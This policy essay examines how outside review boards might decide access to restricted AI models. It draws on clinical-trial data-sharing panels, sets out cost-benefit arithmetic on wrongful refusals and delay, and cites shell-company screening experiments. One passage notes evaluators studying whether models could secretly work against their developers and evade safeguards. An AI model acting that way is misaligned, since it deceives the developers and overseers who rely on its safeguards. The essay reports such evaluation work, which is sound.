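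CSDR later cut the legal stage to 1.4 months for proposals submitted in 2021, according to its *Metrics*, while the panel's review still took a month. The four teams that had gained access to the data when CSDR compiled those figures had waited 5.5 months on average, but four teams are too few to show whether the whole process had become much faster.

Applicants can also face long delays that review panels don't control. *Data-sharing and re-analysis for main studies assessed by the European Medicines Agency* describes a research group that asked YODA for data from three studies in May 2020. The data weren't ready until March 2021, and the group received them in October 2021, 17 months after asking.

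The same group asked Vivli, a newer American platform, for six studies from three sponsors. It was unclear at first who held the data for one of them. Once Vivli had settled that, Pfizer refused access because it thought the group's approach lacked scientific merit. Vivli has an independent panel, but its *Independent Review Panel Charter* (2025) makes review by the panel optional for the organisations that share data, and some may decline a request under their own criteria. When review is optional, a company can keep control of the decisions it cares about most.

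More CSDR applicants dropped out than the panel rejected. Kochhar's slides show 111 proposals that ended in withdrawal or unanswered messages before the researchers got any data, compared with 57 rejections. Some applicants will have lost interest or found other data. Others may have given up because the process was slow, and a rejection rate would not count them.

AI developers can avoid the worst of these delays because most of their customers accept standard terms without negotiation. But an AI board with the 30-day limit that CSDR and Vivli give their panels would still be slow compared with Anthropic's targets of two days and two weeks for its two lower security tiers.

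### The argument over low use

In 2016, researchers at the Duke Clinical Research Institute, which runs its own data-sharing platform, measured the use of shared clinical trial data by counting every proposal submitted to the platforms they studied through the end of 2015. Researchers had requested data from only 505 of the 3,255 available trials, about 16%, according to Clinical Research News' *Researchers Find Uses for Open Access Trial Databases* (2016). The review boards had rejected 12 of the 177 proposals that met the initial requirements.

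Only five of the 113 projects with signed agreements set out to re-analyse a trial's main result, though supporters of data sharing had hoped that outsiders would check the drug companies' claims. Ann Marie Navar, the study's lead author, blamed incentives, telling Applied Clinical Trials that nobody funds this kind of checking, that leading journals rarely publish a study confirming an earlier one, and that scientists prefer to pursue their own questions. The Duke team also thought the platforms had failed to publicise themselves.

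The argument continued in 2019, when CSDR's panel members questioned whether their model could last. Researchers were submitting fewer than 100 proposals a year, and more than half of the studies on the site had never been requested. Of the teams that had gained access, 54 (24%) had never logged in. Kochhar and colleagues found this puzzling, given how much work both sides had done by then.

At the workshop, Kochhar called 80 papers a low return on the time and money involved. Another participant replied that old data can also help scientists design better trials. Kochhar agreed but said most users so far had wanted to do new research, not plan trials.

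Researchers had requested 75% of YODA's trials by November 2019, a much larger share than CSDR's, although CSDR received about four times as many requests. The difference in percentages mostly reflects how each scheme built its list. YODA started with a short list of trials that scientists were likely to want and added others on request, while CSDR's sponsors prepared thousands of studies in advance.

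The cost argument also applies only partly to the panels. Kochhar and colleagues name the secure online workspaces, with their licensed software, as an expensive part of the system. A sponsor would have most of that expense even if it decided on requests itself instead of using a panel. None of these sources gives a cost per panel decision, which an AI developer would want to know.

The approval figures also do not show whether review discouraged people from applying. A scientist who heard that the process took six months and required a statistician might never have applied. Kochhar and colleagues suspect that the demand for statistical skill favours well-funded institutions. Researchers in the United States submitted 35% of the proposals, while those in poorer countries submitted very few.

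### What a board adds

An outside board's main advantage is that it doesn't gain from the sale of access. In a dispute like the one over Cursor, a board could ask only whether the proposed safeguards were good enough.

But the board's independence has to be credible to outsiders. CSDR and the drug companies chose the first panel, and researchers didn't regard it as truly independent. In February 2015 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity with its own large endowment, took over as secretariat. It then appointed a new five-member panel, which Wellcome's *New independent review panel for clinical data sharing website appointed* describes as "completely separate" from the companies.

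The companies still paid, and under the 2025 charter sponsors must disclose every payment they make to panel members, who earn a fee for each review whatever they decide. An independent consultant has since replaced Wellcome, a rich charity, as secretariat. The charter still guarantees the panel's independence, but a single consultant probably has less power than Wellcome did to resist a group of drug companies.

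YODA depends even more heavily on money from one company, Johnson & Johnson. Under their agreement, YODA has the final say on every request and publishes its reviews. This is decent protection against interference in a single case, but the company could presumably stop funding the whole scheme.

Boards also have to give reasons. CSDR publishes the outcome of every request and the grounds for any rejection, so applicants can fix what was wrong and newcomers can learn from other people's mistakes. By contrast, when OpenAI refuses someone access to its security scheme, its support staff can't explain the checks behind the refusal.

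A single panel can apply the same standard to many companies' data. In 2018 Vivli asked to use the panel that Wellcome ran for CSDR, with the same criteria. The panel considered 16 Vivli proposals between January and September 2019. It approved 11 unchanged, four with minor edits, and one after the applicants resubmitted it.

Separate boards can still disagree. *Ethics approval in applications for open-access clinical trial data* found little agreement among data providers about whether a researcher needs ethics committee approval. If OpenAI and Anthropic each set up a board, one might well approve a testing firm that the other rejects on the same evidence.

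The medical panels offer fewer ways to appeal. A rejected applicant can revise a proposal and send it back to the same people, but neither CSDR's charter nor Vivli's provides for an appeal to anyone else. The lack of outside review matters little when most rejections concern an unclear statistics section, but it would matter more to a security researcher who had sent all the right evidence and thought the panel had misread it.

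### What a board can't find out

CSDR's panel judges conflicts of interest "with the information provided" by the applicant and doesn't visit laboratories or interview colleagues. A board for AI would have much the same limitation if a criminal group applied through a front company posing as a security firm. It would need the developer, the government or the applicant's institution to share what they know. An outside panel that works only from the application form might therefore make worse decisions about dangerous applicants than the developer's own staff.

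A board also doesn't know what happens after it approves a request. YODA has dealt with this by controlling the data. For its first partner, the medical device company Medtronic, it sent approved researchers the files and asked for certificates of destruction when their agreements expired. Johnson & Johnson's data stay on a secure platform, and researchers can't download anything from it. Anyone who wants to work outside the platform must justify it separately, and YODA sometimes refuses.

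Ross and colleagues report no known case of researchers passing the data on. For Johnson & Johnson's data, the platform is much of the reason, because researchers who never hold the file can't easily leak it. An AI board could likewise grant API access more readily than access to weights.

An AI review board would have to rely on the developer to learn which of its approvals were mistakes. Suppose it approves a hospital group to use a model for penetration testing, and an employee later uses the model to attack a supplier. The developer's monitoring staff might discover this and close the account. Unless they also tell the board, its members will still think the approval was sound and will judge the next hospital in the same way.

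### Outside bodies in AI

None of the AI schemes described so far lets an outside board decide whether an applicant gets access. Anthropic reviews applicants for its top security tier with the US government, and officials helped choose GPT-5.6's first customers. These officials are outsiders, but unlike CSDR, they don't publish their names, criteria or reasons.

Several other arrangements sound similar but do a different job. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes agreements OpenAI signed in November 2026 with four organisations that will examine its models from inside the company. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will carry out two assessments, one of alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and one of monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's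 largest training run of a particular kind. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

These evaluators get unusually deep access, including source code, training data and conversations with OpenAI's researchers. They could find that a model is too dangerous for some customers, but the work ITPro describes doesn't include deciding which customers, or whether OpenAI was right to turn down a freelance tester.

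OpenAI says the agreements also support its commitments under the White House accord, a voluntary agreement on safety controls between the Trump administration and six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. CNA reported that at a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would set up an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. They also aim to have an independent committee of each company's board meet by 31 January 2027 to review whether the company is keeping to the accord. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by the same date.

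The committees are poorly suited to hearing appeals because their members are company directors, who owe duties to the company, and because a committee that reviews compliance with a whole accord has no time for individual applications. The external auditors are more promising. An auditor who already checks whether a developer's controls work could also check a sample of its access decisions, if the developer agreed to add this to the contract.

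### How many cases a board can handle

The simplest design is a board that decides every application. If it decided 20 a week, or about 1,000 a year, and each member spent two hours on every file, reading alone would take each member 40 hours a week. The members would have to work full time or take turns. CSDR's panel, by comparison, received 409 proposals in a little under six years, or fewer than two a week.

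A board that makes a thousand decisions a year is far too slow for a scheme like Trusted Access, which aims to have thousands of members. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of users, and if they all applied, the board would take 200 years to decide the first 200,000 applications.

The developer could pay for more boards, but it would need ten to handle 10,000 applications a year, and applicants would soon notice if some were stricter than others. If each board had five full-time members on $200,000 a year, the salaries would come to $10 million, or $1,000 an application. A developer could afford this for a large customer, but it would be far too much to spend on a student who wants slightly fewer refusals.

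A board could decide every case for the most dangerous kinds of access, which have fewer applicants. A board that reviewed 20 applicants a week would have needed seven and a half weeks for the roughly 150 organisations that joined Project Glasswing in June 2026, slightly less time than the list had stayed closed. This design would suit access to a dangerous model's weights even better.

For everything else, a board could take only hard cases and appeals. The drug company CSL Behring does something like this with its trial data. According to the data policy in *Natural history of preexisting AAV5 antibodies in adults with hemophilia B*, a study the company funded, an internal committee evaluates each request. If it declines one, an independent review follows, apparently without the applicant having to ask.

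A developer that receives 10,000 applications a year might approve most of them quickly and refuse 1,000. Its staff might send the board another 300 that they can't decide, such as one from a small testing firm with excellent published work but no accreditation. If 300 of the refused applicants appealed, the board would have 600 cases a year, or about 12 a week, a manageable load for one board.

Under this design, the developer chooses what counts as a hard case, so it could keep an awkward decision about a competitor away from the board. It could also keep appeals down by making refusals vague or by not telling applicants that they can appeal. The rules should therefore let applicants go to the board directly and require automatic referral of certain cases, including any refusal of a company that competes with the developer.

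A board could instead audit a random sample of the developer's past decisions, which is a good way to find common mistakes. Suppose the board rereads 200 of the 1,000 refusals and concludes that 20 of them (10%) were wrong. Allowing for chance, the developer probably made between 60 and 140 mistaken refusals that year. The developer could then look for the cause, such as a rule that rejects temporary passports.

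Sampling is much worse at finding rare mistakes. Suppose nine of the 9,000 people the developer approved are criminals. A random sample of 200 approvals would miss all nine about 82% of the time. Even if the board picked one of them, the file might look normal. To find bad approvals, auditors should start with accounts that the developer later suspended and work back to what its reviewers knew at the time.

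An audit also comes too late for the person it concerns, unless the developer reopens every case that the board thinks was decided wrongly. For most large schemes, it would be sensible to have one board hear appeals and hard cases and spend about a day each week reviewing a random sample of decisions. The sample would include people who gave up, such as volunteers, whom the board would miss if it saw only appeals, because people who appeal tend to be confident, persistent and good at paperwork.

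### Rules for an AI board

A security board needs at least one person who has carried out authorised attacks professionally and one who defends systems at an ordinary organisation with a small budget. It should also have an expert on fraud or company ownership, and a lay member, as CSDR does. A maintainer of open-source software would be useful because large firms already have many other ways to express their views. CSDR's panel can call on outside specialists when a proposal needs them, and an AI board that also covered biology would have to do the same.

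Someone other than the developer's management should appoint the board's members. A charity or a university could appoint them, as Wellcome and Yale did for medical data. Members should serve fixed terms and be hard to dismiss for an unpopular decision. CSDR's terms are two years at first and Vivli's are three. The developer would pay into a fund in advance, so that it couldn't punish the board by delaying payment.

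Conflicts of interest will be common, because anyone who knows enough about hacking to judge these applications probably works for a firm that wants access too. Members should publicly declare their employers, clients and shareholdings, and leave the room when an applicant competes with a firm they have declared. A board of five with a quorum of three could still decide if two members stepped aside.

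YODA's blind review could remove some of the remaining bias. The AI developer needs to know that an applicant is real, but staff could check identity first and then give the board evidence of the applicant's work without the name. A famous security company and an unknown one would then have to make the same case. This would work poorly for applicants whose work identifies them, such as the maker of Windows.

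Confidentiality is a harder problem for an AI board than for the medical panels. YODA can release an approved research proposal in full because scientists expect to publish. A company that wants to test a power grid may have to describe the grid's weak points in its application, and criminals could use a published list of approved companies to choose whose credentials to steal. The board should read these applications on a system it can't copy from, and publish statistics instead of case files. If a refusal depends on secret intelligence, at least one board member would need a security clearance to judge whether the intelligence is about the right person.

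Review deadlines should depend on what the applicant loses by waiting. A deadline of ten working days for hard cases in security work would be close to Anthropic's two-week target. A 30-day review would use up about half of an eight-week head start on a model's public release. Applicants also need time to appeal. The European Medicines Agency allows 15 working days when it refuses to release documents, according to *Open data 5 years on*, and the same period would be reasonable here. During an appeal, applicants could keep any lower tier of access they already qualify for.

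A deadline has little force if nothing happens when the board misses it. Automatic approval after a missed deadline might be fine for a low tier of access, but it would be reckless for a model that can hack into a bank, because an attacker could apply when the board is busy. For higher tiers, the board could publish every missed deadline and call in reserve members once the queue reaches a fixed length.

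The board would also need a rule for cases where the evidence is evenly balanced. CSDR's panel presumes in favour of access, which suits anonymous medical data. Members of an AI board might lean towards refusal, since wrongly admitting someone could embarrass them in public and wrongly refusing someone rarely would. The rules could therefore require the board to give a reason for refusing anyone low-tier access, and require applicants for the top tier to prove their case.

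Published figures would show whether any of this worked. The most useful would be the number of applications, approvals, refusals and withdrawals for each tier, broken down by type of applicant. The board should report waiting times for the slowest tenth as well as the median, because the median can be short even when a few people wait for months. It should also publish the share of appeals it upheld and the number of licensees the developer later removed for misuse.

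The random samples would give a better estimate of how many refusals were wrong than the appeal figures, because people with weak cases are less likely to appeal. If the board upholds 40% of appeals, the share of all refusals that were wrong is probably lower. Detailed reasons for refusing suspected criminals should stay private, because other criminals could use them to write more convincing applications.

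### Who would set the tiers and run the board

Review boards apply rules that others must write, and in September 2026 two researchers at the SAFE AI Foundation, an American organisation, proposed that outside bodies write them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) sorts AI systems into three tiers. Tier 1 is for learning and contains systems with limited abilities that anyone may use, even anonymously. Tier 2 is for research and development, with identity checks that become stricter as the systems become more capable. Tier 3 covers the most capable systems, which only vetted organisations may use and whose weights nobody may download.

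A system gets a score from 1 to 3 on capability, autonomy, the seriousness of the field it works in, and a combined measure of intended use and demonstrated safety. Its tier is the highest of the four scores:

T = max(T<sub>C</sub>, T<sub>A</sub>, T<sub>D</sub>, T<sub>S</sub>)

For example, an AI teaching assistant might score 1 on everything except autonomy, where it scores 3 because it can act for long periods without supervision. The whole system then goes into Tier 3. Taking the maximum prevents a developer from getting a dangerous system into a low tier by calling it educational. It also means one harsh score can shut the public out of a system that is harmless in every other way.

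Toh and Jain want an independent body to certify these assignments and regulators, not developers, to manage access. This would reduce the commercial pressure on decisions about how dangerous a model is. But the tiers describe systems, and the proposal has no procedure for individual applicants. It reserves Tier 3 for vetted organisations without specifying what evidence they must provide, how long vetting may take or where rejected organisations can appeal. A review board of the kind described above could fill that gap.

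Developers could also share a board. American stockbrokers already fund a shared regulator, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes rules for its members and can fine or expel them, under the supervision of a federal agency. A similar body for AI could keep one set of criteria and one pool of reviewers, and an applicant could send evidence to every developer at once. The Wellcome panel did this on a small scale when it served both CSDR and Vivli.

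FINRA is an imperfect model for an access board because it mainly polices the firms that fund it, while an access board would mostly judge outsiders who have no vote in how it works. The largest developers would pay most of the board's bills and might prefer rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, so a government agency would need to supervise it in public. Because developers would share the board, a tester it wrongly refused would lose access to every developer's models at once, and she would need a second panel with different members to hear her appeal.

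## What stricter screening costs in wrongful refusals, delay and lost uptake

When a developer tightens its screening, it turns away some honest applicants along with the dangerous ones. The seven cases handled this differently.

| Case | Who decides | Published criteria | Admitted | Time taken | Appeal | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 2020 to 2022 | OpenAI | For products, not for the waiting list | Over 300 live applications after nine months | Days to months on the waiting list, then typically two business days for review | None known, but developers got feedback | OpenAI ended both checks |
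| Claude Mythos by invitation | Anthropic | None at first | About 50, then about 150 more | Eight weeks between the two groups | None | Application form and published tiers |
| Trusted Access for Cyber | OpenAI | Requirements, but not how OpenAI weighs them | No figure published | No figure published | None, though some applicants can retry | New tiers, with the upper one closed to most individuals |
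| GPT-5.6 preview | OpenAI with US officials | None | About 20 | 13 days until public release | None known | Public release |
| Routers and gateways | OpenAI | None | No figure published | No figure published | Unclear | None yet |
| OpenAI's biology schemes | OpenAI | Principles, but not how OpenAI weighs them | No figure published | No figure published | No outside review | Opened to organisations outside the US |
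| Clinical trial data (CSDR) | Five outside members | Yes | 338 of 531 requests | 6.4 months on average | Resubmission to the same panel | Faster legal agreements |

None of the seven gives a refused applicant a clear right to appeal to someone who wasn't involved in the original decision. Only CSDR, which shares medical data, publishes the number of requests it rejects.

Most of the later changes made access easier. Developers may have started out stricter than they needed to be, but a sensible restriction can also become pointless within months as rival models catch up. Developers sometimes knowingly accept wrongful refusals. When Anthropic released Fable 5, Dianne Penn, one of its product heads, told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and that its filters might divert some legitimate security work.

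According to De Mooy, the US government's list of approved organisations had roughly 100 members by August. De Mooy expects that researchers, smaller firms and civil society groups will never have the standing to negotiate a place on it.

### Ten misusers among 10,000 applicants

The AI developers don't publish the figures needed to measure their screening mistakes, so this example uses invented numbers. Suppose 10,000 people apply for a model that helps with security work, and 10 of them would misuse it. The developer can choose a light check or a strict one.

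| | Light check | Strict check |
|---|---|---|
| Misusers stopped, out of 10 | 5 | 8 |
| Honest applicants refused, out of 9,990 | About 200 (2%) | About 2,000 (20%) |
| Wrongful refusals per misuser stopped | 40 | 250 |
| Honest people among those refused | 97.6% | 99.6% |

The strict check stops three more misusers than the light check and refuses about 1,800 more honest people, or about 600 wrongful refusals for each extra misuser stopped. The strict check's average is lower, at 250, because it includes the five misusers that the light check would have stopped anyway.

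Refusing applicants at random would turn away 999 honest people for every misuser, the same ratio as in the applicant pool. By this measure, the light check does 25 times better than chance, but the additional refusals from stricter screening do less than twice as well as chance.

Even under the strict check, 996 of every 1,000 people refused are honest (last row of the table), so treating a refusal as a mark against an applicant would nearly always penalize an honest person.

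### When strictness pays

Let H be the average harm that one more misuser would do with access, and C the average loss from refusing one honest applicant, including the loss to people she would have protected. The strict check is worth having if the harm it prevents exceeds the loss it causes:

3H > 1,800C, or H > 600C

More generally, let b be the share of applicants who would misuse access. Let d be the extra share of misusers that the strict check stops (here 30 percentage points) and r the extra share of honest applicants it refuses (18 points). Strictness then pays when

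H / C > (1 − b) / b × r / d

The base rate, b, makes an enormous difference. If a wrongful refusal costs $2,000 on average, the strict check breaks even at these levels of harm:

| Misusers among applicants | Wrongful refusals per extra misuser stopped | Break-even harm per misuser |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,000 | $12 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 600 | $1.2 million |
| 1 in 100 | 59 | $119,000 |
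| 1 in 10 | 5 | $11,000 |

With the base rate held at 1 in 1,000, the right check depends on how much harm each misuser would do. If each would do $50,000 of harm by sending spam, the strict check prevents $150,000 of harm and costs honest applicants $3.6 million. If each would do $20 million of damage to hospitals, it prevents $60 million of harm at the same cost. A developer facing the spam should use the light check and one facing the hospital attacks should use the strict check, even though their applicants are equally honest.

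For a dangerous model's weights, H is much larger still, so a developer could reasonably refuse nearly all applicants.

Developers don't know any of these quantities precisely. They can learn something about b from the accounts they suspend, but skilled attackers may never get caught, and a more permissive model will probably attract more attackers. C is just as uncertain because a few refusals may account for most of the loss. If just one of the 1,800 extra refusals stops someone from fixing a flaw that later causes $5 million of damage, the average loss per refusal rises by about $2,800, and the break-even harm more than doubles, to about $2.9 million. A developer that looked only at typical applicants, most of whom lose very little, would miss this loss.

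### What the wait costs

Applicants whom a developer eventually approves also lose the use of the system while they wait. Suppose all 10,000 apply when the scheme opens, and five reviewers each clear eight files a day. At 40 files a day, the last applicant waits 250 working days, or about a year, and the average applicant waits half as long.

If the model stays restricted for 50 working weeks and a refusal costs an honest applicant $2,000 over that period, each week of access is worth $40. An average wait of 25 weeks therefore costs $1,000. The strict check approves about 8,000 honest applicants, who together lose $8 million by waiting. The 2,000 it wrongly refuses lose $4 million. **In this example, delay does twice as much damage as wrongful refusal.**

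Stricter screening also makes applicants wait longer. A reviewer who handles eight files a day spends about an hour on each. If the strict check takes two hours, the reviewers need 500 working days to review every application, and half the applicants are still waiting when the year of restricted access ends.

The developer could instead hire 125 reviewers and finish the one-hour checks in ten working days. That would still take 1,250 reviewer-days and, at $500 a day, cost $625,000. Recruiting and training so many people for two weeks of work would add to the cost, but the total would probably be far less than $8 million. The developer has too little reason to hire them, though, because it pays the reviewers while applicants bear most of the cost of waiting.

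Real schemes also slow down as they become stricter. Anthropic aimed to decide within two business days when its Cyber Verification Program had a single level of access, but its target for penetration testers is now two weeks. The identity check may be only a small part of the wait. In August, OpenAI warned applicants to its security scheme that verification could be quick, but that access also depended on the broader review and account setup.

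A delay is easier to bear when applicants know how long it will last. Gold (2026), in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, reports that OpenAI accepted the limits on GPT-5.6 as a path to launching it publicly. Sam Altman hoped to widen the release a "couple of weeks later", according to The Decoder, and OpenAI did so after 13 days. A security team can plan around a two-week wait, but if the length is unknown, it can do little except perhaps choose another supplier.

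### How many people end up using the system

Refusals, delays and abandoned applications all reduce uptake. If 10% of honest applicants abandon a long form, a strict check refuses 20% of the rest, and 24% of those approved never log in, only about 55% use the model (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.76). The first two figures are invented, but the 24% comes from CSDR, where that share of research teams never opened the data they had spent months obtaining. The non-use rate for an AI model may well be lower, because a model is easier to start using than a set of patient records.

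Companies that sell faster identity checks publish figures for abandoned applications that vary widely by product and market. Developers should treat these figures cautiously, because the vendors benefit if abandonment looks like a serious problem. Applicants who leave a form unfinished may also have lost interest, returned on another device, or been criminals unwilling to show a passport. A developer can get better evidence by phoning a random sample of the people who dropped out. The effort could be worthwhile, since CSDR lost more proposals because applicants dropped out than because it rejected them.

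### When another model will do

The harm from admitting a misuser and the loss from refusing an honest applicant both depend on what each would use if refused. Either can download an open model and run it on their own hardware. Kimi K3, an open model that beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on a benchmark in July, had already caught up with closed models on some tasks, though perhaps not on breaking into networks. If Anthropic's June estimate is right, many other companies will match its Mythos models between December 2026 and June 2027, but some of these competing models will also be closed.

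If an open model gives both attackers and defenders 80% of what they would get from the restricted one, refusing a misuser prevents only a fifth as much harm, and refusing an honest applicant causes only a fifth as much loss. Because both shrink by the same proportion, the strict check is still worthwhile when H is more than 600 times C. But each correct decision is worth much less. In the hospital example, the net benefit of the strict check falls from about $56 million to $11 million, while reading the files costs as much as before.

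The substitute may also help one side more than the other. A criminal can use an unapproved Chinese model, but a bank's security team might not be allowed to. If the open model gives attackers 80% of the benefit and defenders only 50%, the original H has to be more than 1,500 times C before stricter screening is worthwhile. For code review, defenders may have the better substitute, because they can use a closed model on general sale whose safeguards would block an attacker. If defenders get 80% of the benefit from their substitutes and attackers get 50%, the factor falls to 240.

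A screen therefore needs an expiry date, or at least a regular review, because continuing to reject one in five honest applicants makes little sense once anyone can download an equally capable model.

### What happened when researchers tested financial firms

The strict check in the example is better than a lottery, but evidence from finance suggests that real checks can be nearly as bad as one.

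Political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested firms that set up companies for clients. International rules require these firms to identify a company's real owner, because criminals use shell companies to hide money. In 2010 and 2011 they sent 7,146 emails to almost 3,800 firms, posing as 21 invented consultants who wanted to set up a company. They randomly assigned the consultants' profiles, some of which looked harmless while others suggested corruption or terrorist financing. Each email asked which identity documents the firm would need.

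They repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 emails. By then many governments had tightened their rules on company ownership. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, compare the two rounds:

| Response, as a share of all emails | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refused the customer | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Asked for certified photo identification | 9.7% | 5.6% |
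| Asked for an uncertified copy | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Offered a company with no identification | 8.7% | 10.0% |

Firms refused more customers in the second round, but they also offered more companies without checking who the customers were. The two groups of firms were different and the increase in unchecked offers is small, so the evidence is too weak to conclude that stricter rules made things worse, though there is no sign that they helped.

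Firms also turned away harmless-looking customers about as often as suspicious ones, so most of the refusals fell on honest customers and did little good.

*Global Shell Games* (Sharman, 2014) reports two exceptions: firms were more careful about signs of terrorist financing, and American firms responded to a false claim that the US tax authority enforced the ownership rules. Firms may screen better when they expect someone to check their work.

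Banks did no better than the company-formation firms. For *Banking bad?* (2024), Findley, Nielson and Sharman formed real shell companies and asked all the world's internationally connected banks for corporate accounts. The banks barely distinguished between risky and innocuous companies, if at all, and offering more money made no difference. The researchers suspect that bank staff follow fixed routines. An email exchange is only the first step in opening an account, so some banks might have caught the risky companies later.

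AI developers could easily fall into the same habit. A reviewer can follow the procedure by ticking off a passport, a certificate and a signed statement, yet learn nothing about risk. Unverified statements are especially weak evidence. In early 2022, when owners did not have to prove their details to Britain's company register, it listed a Mr Jesus Christ who lived in "Heaven". Anthropic likewise relies on applicants' word that they run background checks on their staff.

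A developer could run a similar experiment on its own screen. It could recruit honest volunteers with awkward circumstances, such as a temporary passport or a one-person business, and testers who apply with a plausible but false purpose. The results would let it estimate how often it refuses honest applicants and how often it approves dishonest ones, which it can't do from complaints and suspended accounts.

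Banks have also dropped whole groups of customers, such as money-transfer firms and charities that work in war zones, because checking each one costs more than the account earns. Bankers call this de-risking. OpenAI and Anthropic do something similar when they close their penetration-testing tiers to individual applicants. Such a rule is easy to apply and understand, but it refuses every honest member of the group. If 1,000 of the 10,000 imaginary applicants are individuals and 2 of them are misusers, excluding them all wrongly refuses 499 people for each misuser stopped. Moving from the light check to the strict one wrongly refuses about 600 for each extra misuser stopped. Excluding individuals is therefore nearly as wasteful, even though they are twice as risky as the average applicant in this example.

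### Ways to refuse fewer honest applicants

The most effective remedy is to reserve the strict check for dangerous access. Suppose 9,000 of the applicants need only a lower tier and 1,000 want the top one, with five misusers in each group. A light check for the lower tier and a strict check for the top tier would refuse about 380 honest people and stop six or seven misusers on average. Using the strict check for everybody would stop eight misusers but refuse 2,000 honest people. The one or two extra misusers who get through under the tiered system would have access only to the lower tier.

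This works if the lower tier is useful. Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's lower tier, still blocked nearly all advanced security requests in August, so it was of little use to penetration testers. Lower tiers can also become stricter over time. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will require phishing-resistant sign-in and ban long-lived API keys even for Defense Access, its lowest tier. Both precautions are sensible, but volunteers will find them harder to arrange than companies will.

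Provisional access helps when the developer can't confidently classify applicants as honest or likely to misuse the system. In the original example, the light check would admit about 1,800 honest people and three misusers whom the strict check would refuse. The developer could admit them all for a trial period and watch their requests closely. If monitoring catches half of the misusers before they do serious harm, refusing the whole group is worthwhile only when H is more than 1,200 times C, twice the earlier figure. If it catches 90%, H must be more than 6,000 times C.

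Provisional access works only if monitoring is fast, but the outsiders who reportedly used Mythos Preview through a contractor's login kept their access for two weeks. Provisional access is also impossible for model weights, and it works poorly for customers with zero data retention unless automated systems can replace human review.

Deadlines limit delay, but a reviewer who is short of time can meet one by refusing the applicant. If reviewers reject the last 500 files unread, almost all the people they turn away will be honest. De Mooy's plan for government reviews of models would limit officials to a fixed set of outcomes, including approval with conditions and a short delay to wait for more evidence, and would require written reasons for each. A developer could adopt the same rule for applicants, so that a reviewer who hasn't finished has to name the missing evidence and set a date.

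Giving reasons takes little effort and probably prevents many repeated failures. After CSDR's panel explained its early rejections, researchers revised and resubmitted most of the proposals. Anthropic tells rejected applicants to check that they used the right account and the right kind of verification, which suggests that some refusals result from simple mistakes. OpenAI gives reasons only in some cases. Members who lose access because of their plan or security settings get a notice of the requirement they no longer meet, according to OpenAI's November guide. But support staff can't explain a failed identity check. A user in the forum thread *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026) saw the message "Your identity couldn't be verified or your account is ineligible at this time", which doesn't distinguish between two problems with different solutions.

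Attackers can learn what to change from detailed reasons for a refusal. A developer can reduce this risk by giving specific reasons for problems with documents or account settings and only general ones for suspected fraud.

Appeals are worth having if the second reviewer learns something the first one didn't know. Suppose 500 of the 2,000 wrongly refused applicants appeal, and the reviewer restores 400 of them but also lets in one misuser. A developer that was right to choose the strict check, because H was more than 600 times C, would be worse off. If the reviewer had better evidence and let in only one misuser for every 1,600 honest people, appeals would be worthwhile as long as H was less than 1,600 times C. The reviewer should therefore be able to call a client, look at published work or ask a specialist. A more lenient reviewer isn't enough, and neither is another run of the same automated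 test, which is roughly what OpenAI's retries offer.

Applicants who have passed a careful inspection elsewhere shouldn't have to repeat it, and accepting the earlier result saves everyone time. Anthropic already accepts testing accreditations such as CREST and CHECK from security firms, and independent security audits from companies with their own red teams.

Recognizing other developers' decisions becomes risky when they share refusals as well as approvals. If three developers each use the strict check and make mistakes independently, an honest applicant has a 0.8% chance of being refused by all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), compared with 20% if they share one decision. But sharing keeps more misusers out, since a misuser who can try all three has a 49% chance of getting in somewhere, compared with 20% under a shared decision. In practice, mistakes overlap, so the differences would be smaller.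 For most tiers, developers should accept each other's approvals and treat a refusal elsewhere as a reason to look more closely. Sharing refusals makes more sense for the few models that could do extreme harm.

A developer also has to decide whose checks to trust, and reputation can be misleading. In the first shell-company experiment, a customer seeking an untraceable company had to approach an average of more than 25 firms in offshore financial centres, which are notorious for secrecy. In the rich countries of the OECD, many of which had helped write the rules, the average was about 10.
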